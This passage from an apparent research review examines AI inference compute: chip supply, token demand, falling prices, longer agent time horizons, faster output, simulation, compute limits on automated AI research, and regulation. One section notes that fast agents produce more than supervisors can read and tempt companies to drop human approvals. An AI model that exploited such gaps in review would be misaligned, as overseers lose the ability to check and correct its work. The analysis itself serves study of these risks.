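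Other assumptions make the estimates too high. One is that every chip serves models, with none left for training. Another is that every chip runs a model the size of Kimi K2.6, though Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Much of the hardware also belongs to companies that don't run the leading models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

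### Supply is growing quickly

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the capacity to run a given model to grow about 3.4-fold a year, the same rate it estimated for arithmetic capacity. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower of the two sets the limit in the long run.

By November, the estimate for agents was higher. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models, and estimated that capacity for agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains that the index covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This gap is what one would expect if memory had been limiting agents and newer chips had better memory.

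The two Epoch AI figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a projection for one model and the second measures a past year with a different method. According to Mantell and Stewart, growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continues, growth in the total stock will also settle near 2.5-fold a year, and any faster growth in capacity for agents will have to come from better chips and software.

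Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB300 racks on recorded coding sessions, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. This is the manufacturer's best case for its own product, and the typical gain could be much smaller, depending on how many agents share a rack and how fast each must run. But even a third of that gain in ordinary use would matter a great deal, because Quilici and colleagues regard electric power as a critical constraint on data centers.

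Memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Delays in building data centers could push these dates back.

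### Demand may be growing faster

Epoch AI's best evidence on demand is token counts. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts had been growing about tenfold per year. They probably include input tokens, so the number of output tokens is much smaller. If Google's models process eight input tokens for every output token, they generate about 130 million output tokens a second.

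Epoch AI considered what would happen if ordinary programmers used AI as much as the heaviest users do. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens each per day. About 14 million programmers worldwide use AI daily. At those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could supply only 500 million a second with the longest inputs.

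If demand grows tenfold per year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 2.9 each year. If supply grows 4.6-fold, as in the November estimate, the factor is 2.2. Suppose the world's chips can meet five times the present demand. That surplus would last about 18 months at the slower rate of supply growth and about 25 months at the faster one. The faster growth would therefore delay a shortage by about seven months, but not prevent it, if demand kept growing tenfold per year.

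There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Apple's $300 is a limit, not an average, and Meta's employees are unlikely to be typical. As Epoch AI acknowledges, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these token counts are, and a switch to smaller models can multiply the number of tokens without requiring more chips. If the counts include cached text, longer agent runs inflate them too. Cached text made up over 90% of the tokens in the Bun project.

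Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month, and that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold per year. But Fortune (2026) described several measures of AI spending that had begun to fall. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the drop in one of them to a split between a few technology companies that buy the best models and a wider economy that uses cheaper ones. Use may not have fallen, though, because token prices were also dropping.

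### What prices and quotas suggest

If there were already too few chips to run agents, providers would have to raise prices or ration access. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic had cut quotas during peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. This suggests that capacity was short only at busy times. A long task that nobody is waiting for could run overnight instead.

List prices show little sign of a general shortage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices fell for small and medium-sized models but held steady or fell more slowly for the most capable ones. Anthropic canceled its planned September 2026 price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens. Epoch AI had predicted that a shortage would make large models more expensive and push everyday users toward small ones. Steady prices for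 the most capable models only partly fit that prediction, since companies can also charge more for them because those models have few rivals.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents per question. The decline is steepest when an ability is new, at about 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, whose benchmarks include software engineering, found that prices fell five- to tenfold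 per year.

Buyers have seen much less of this in their bills. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) assembled about 21,000 list prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model, compared month to month, fell by only about 10% per year. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes the yearly decline by two thirds.

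These results differ so much because they measure prices for different kinds of buyer. Roodman and Bye consider a buyer who wants a fixed score and switches to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. Many real buyers instead spend the savings on better answers, by moving to newer models that reason for longer. Zhu's price per task is therefore the better guide to next year's bill for someone who runs agents on long tasks. The 13-fold decline shows how soon today's hardest benchmark questions may become cheap to answer.

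Chips could also end up in surplus. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices fall, because the companies that issued them borrowed to build data centers before they had tenants. Li and Bye calculate that even if only a fifth of the industry's planned chips served paying customers, they could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold per year. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will fall or many of the chips will stand idle.

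## What could agents do with faster or cheaper hardware?

Better hardware can make tokens cheaper, make a single model write faster, or make simulations cheaper to run, but one gain doesn't always bring the others. A provider that runs more agents on each rack lowers the price of a token but slows down every agent, and neither change helps a robot predict how a cup will slide.

### Cheaper tokens

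With cheaper tokens, an agent can attempt longer tasks for the same money. AISI's estimate that 20 times the budget raises the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from 2 hours to 14 allows a rough forecast of how much longer. If the time horizon grows as a fixed power of the budget, that power is

ln(14/2) / ln(20) ≈ 0.65,

and ten times the budget gives 10^0.65, or about 4.5 times the time horizon.

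| Tokens per task | 80% time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | AISI's estimate |
| 50 million | 14 hours | AISI's estimate |
| 500 million | about 60 hours | Extrapolation |
| 5 billion | about 280 hours | Extrapolation |

The single model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which gives an exponent of 0.6, similar to the previous one.

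If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to 13-fold per year, then in 11 to 17 months a budget ten times as large will cost no more than today's. Users would have to switch to newer models to get most of that saving, because list prices for an unchanged model fall slowly.

The forecast is based on two estimates, and the higher one exceeds the longest task AISI used. The forecast also conflicts with another of AISI's figures. By the formula, a 40-hour task would take about 250 million tokens, but AISI expects a week's work to take billions. If AISI's figure is more accurate, the time horizon will grow more slowly than the table shows.

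Hacking tasks also suit large budgets unusually well, because an agent can tell when it has broken into a system, so it can discard what failed and keep trying. AISI thinks gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, and gains on medical advice were close to zero. For such work, the power could be far below 0.65.

Software projects that take people weeks are most likely to benefit. If prices fall five- to tenfold in a year, a project like the $165,000 Bun rewrite would cost $16,500 to $33,000, which many small companies could afford. But Sumner had a working program to copy and about 60,000 tests to check the copy against, while someone who wants a new program has neither. An agent can write its own tests cheaply, but if it has misunderstood what the customer wants, the tests will contain the same misunderstanding.

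Mathematics has a better verifier, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to the same report, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. At ten tokens per line, the long version comes to about 170 million tokens, not counting failed attempts. No team of referees could read that much, but a proof checker can process it. With cheaper tokens, mathematicians could run wide searches on thousands of less famous problems, since a failed attempt costs only the tokens.

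Wide search helps less when nothing can check the results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI, then compared them with the papers that people went on to publish in 2026. Making the population of agents up to 17 times larger brought it closer to the human research, but the gains leveled off well below the human level. (A proposal that matches no published paper may still be a good one, so this measures resemblance to human choices more than quality.)

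Models also have trouble picking out good proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A laboratory that can test only one idea in a hundred gains little from a thousand more ideas if it can't tell which to test.

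Better chips may not make tokens cheaper if the largest buyers bid up the rent on those chips. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will take 40% to 50% of the computing capacity added in 2027. To take 70% in 2028, he says, they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $15 million now. He also says the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If the rent per megawatt tripled over one such generation, the same computation would cost somewhere between the same and 40% less.

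### Faster output

Speed matters most for tasks with deadlines. An agent that reasons for 20,000 tokens before acting needs nine and a half minutes at 35 tokens a second, but only 20 seconds at 1,000. The faster agent might stop a network intruder when the slower one could only report the break-in afterward. A robot reasoning at the faster speed still couldn't catch a falling cup, because it could generate only 500 tokens in the half second available.

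Some users already pay much more for speed. SemiAnalysis reports that many of its engineers accept slightly worse output from Claude to use a mode that writes 2.5 times as fast at six times the price, which they say keeps them in a "flow state". According to the podcast interview, the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract for an "Ultrafast" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These examples show that some buyers value speed for much more than its effect on the cost of a task, but not how much more an agent achieves when it runs faster.

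A fast agent writes more than its supervisors can read. At 1,000 tokens a second, it produces about 2.7 million words in an hour, which would take 180 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at 35 tokens a second, an hour's output takes more than six hours to read. Supervisors therefore have to rely on samples, summaries and automatic checks, and a faster agent can do more damage before anyone checks its work.

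Waiting for human approval limits how much an agent gains from faster hardware. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes between requests for approval, and its supervisor takes two minutes to answer each one. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 minutes to three, so the project moves only four times as fast. The supervisor also goes from spending a sixth of their time on approvals to spending two thirds. A company will then be tempted to drop most of the approvals.

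Coding agents also have to wait for compilers and tests, so generating text 29 times as fast would make a typical step less than four times as fast.

### Cheaper simulation

Faster simulation could let a robot compare plans while it moves. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, so it would have to run 160 times as fast to choose ten actions a second. Nvidia's Cosmos, which took four minutes, would have to run 2,400 times as fast. More chips working in parallel, or better candidate plans, could also provide part of that speedup.

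In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that by 2027 AI systems will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil doesn't say that this depends on simulation, and a trained policy might do these jobs without comparing plans.

Faster simulation won't make the predictions more accurate, and trying more plans can make a model's mistakes more harmful. If a model mispredicts how cloth folds, correcting it takes measurements of real cloth, which robots have to collect in real time.

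Engineers face the same limit when they design products. Chemists looking for drugs can use molecular docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein, to rule out most candidates before making them. According to *TasteBench*, people who design plant-based foods have no such shortcut and need expensive panels of human tasters to judge whether a product tastes like meat or cheese. *TasteBench* offers data for training models to predict those judgments, but the data came from more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 foods.

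Simulation saves the most time when it replaces physical trials. Suppose a team tests 20 prototypes one after another, at two weeks each. If a simulator can rule out 15 of them in advance, the work takes ten weeks instead of 40. Making the simulator a thousand times faster would shorten those ten weeks only if the team could use the extra speed to run more accurate simulations or find better designs. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time, such as checking whether a drug's benefits last for a year.

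### Does compute for experiments limit AI research?

With cheaper tokens, agents could do a great deal of thinking and programming for AI research, but testing an idea often means training a model, which takes chips too. If automated researchers could make do with a fixed stock of chips, AI systems might improve their successors faster and faster, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at over 50%.

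The dispute is about how well labor can substitute for compute. Economists often describe two inputs with the formula

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here R is the pace of progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is the labor of people and agents, and all three equal 1 today. α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, R cannot exceed α^(1/ρ), however much labor the agents supply. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling with α at 0.5.

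| Elasticity of substitution, σ | ρ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | about 100 times |
| 1 | 0 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI, it would limit progress to about six times the present pace. Other estimates, for the wider economy, give ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. With ρ at −0.4, it rises from 6 to 56 if α is 0.2 and falls below 2 if α is 0.8.

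Forethought argues that estimates from factories exaggerate the problem. Economists typically based them on cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labor many thousands of times. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. A better researcher can learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or stop a failing one early. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.

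Forethought says that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is its reply to the objection that only such experiments count, and that they grow along with the models. It concludes that compute probably won't be a serious limit until late in an explosion, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

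Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from whether OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research compute, they got 2.58, which means labor can readily replace compute. When they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labor can't replace such experiments at all. In that case, an intelligence explosion is possible in their model only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider implausible.

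The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant by definition. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

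A more direct approach measures how much compute a good researcher saves. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. One practice problem, left out of the test, was to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model or expert designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

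Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so newer models reach a good result much sooner. The best result they can reach has improved more slowly, as their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of compute used, doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

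*TasteVal* is good evidence that judgment can replace some compute, at least in small experiments with a quick and reliable score. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no idea new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the absence may be due more to what 40 hours on one chip rewards than to a limitation of the models.

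The experiments also suggest that faster hardware could help agents by letting them think more while their experiments run. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking after it started an experiment, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by 38% and it cost 53% more to run, though the confidence interval for the multiplier includes no gain. Writing 200,000 tokens takes about 95 minutes at 35 tokens a second, which is longer than many small experiments last, but just over three minutes at 1,000 tokens a second.

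A researcher who could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the score would stay the same as last time, and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Prediction can make many routine experiments unnecessary, but the results of surprising ideas are the hardest to predict.

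Some improvements may need less experimental compute than others. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating new text, and researchers can check such work by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel also quotes a critic, Cindy Wu, who objects that the hard part is finding a measure worth improving.

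Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be to keep progress from slowing. They estimate that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability by one point. If that point makes research at least 15% more productive, the next point will come at least as quickly. If it adds less, progress slows unless companies add people or chips. They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point and rising, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

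That estimate leaves out better choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*'s recent trend, each additional point on the index is equivalent to about 15% more experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the two effects together would be enough for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI systems directed all research. The effects would not be enough if a third of research spending still went to people and experiments took more than 30%. Applying the same trend to the AI Futures Project's model moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations because both assume that a trend measured on one chip will also hold for research on many thousands of chips.

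### Safety and regulation

A released model can become more dangerous without changing, because cheaper hardware lets its users afford to run it for longer. If a safety test shows that an agent can't complete an attack for $100, that result may hold only until $100 buys ten times as many tokens. A company that runs its own model can test it again and restrict its use, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public. Its users can move it to cheaper chips as soon as they appear. Safety tests therefore need larger budgets than most users can afford at the time. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

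People with the most money will get these abilities first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Toby Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else. Ord said that rich and poor had likewise used the same AI until OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the price. AI developers have even earlier access, since they can run unreleased models on budgets few customers could match.

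Ord also saw a benefit in high running costs, arguing in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that a shift toward spending compute at run time would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If such a model cost ten times as much as a person, few employers would use it, and governments would have some time to prepare. If its cost fell five- to tenfold per year, the recent rate, it would match the human cost in 12 to 17 months.

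Ord also argued that models with public weights matter less if only a rich organization can run them well. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that the shift toward inference scaling would "somewhat lower" their importance. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because any protection from high running costs disappears as hardware gets cheaper.

Ord most directly challenges rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* points out that a model trained with less than that could gain advanced abilities later by using a lot of compute at run time.

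Adding run-time compute to the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A billion tokens is enough for some projects that take people weeks, and a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 6 × 10^19 operations to process that many. It could complete more than 150,000 such runs before the total reached 10^25 operations. A regulator looking for a single dangerous run would need a far lower limit, which would also cover much ordinary work.

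Training compute may still help regulators decide which models to test. McFadyen and colleagues found that some older models soon stopped benefiting from larger run-time compute budgets, so more run-time compute can't make up for every weakness in a model. Regulators can use a training-compute threshold as a first filter if they then test models at large run-time budgets, including some models below the threshold.

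Run-time compute inside AI companies is harder for regulators to see. Ord considers its effects on governance more ambiguous, because developers can use long runs to produce training material for the next model. Developers can also use long runs for research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A rule that counts only training operations would leave out the work of agents that helped design the model.
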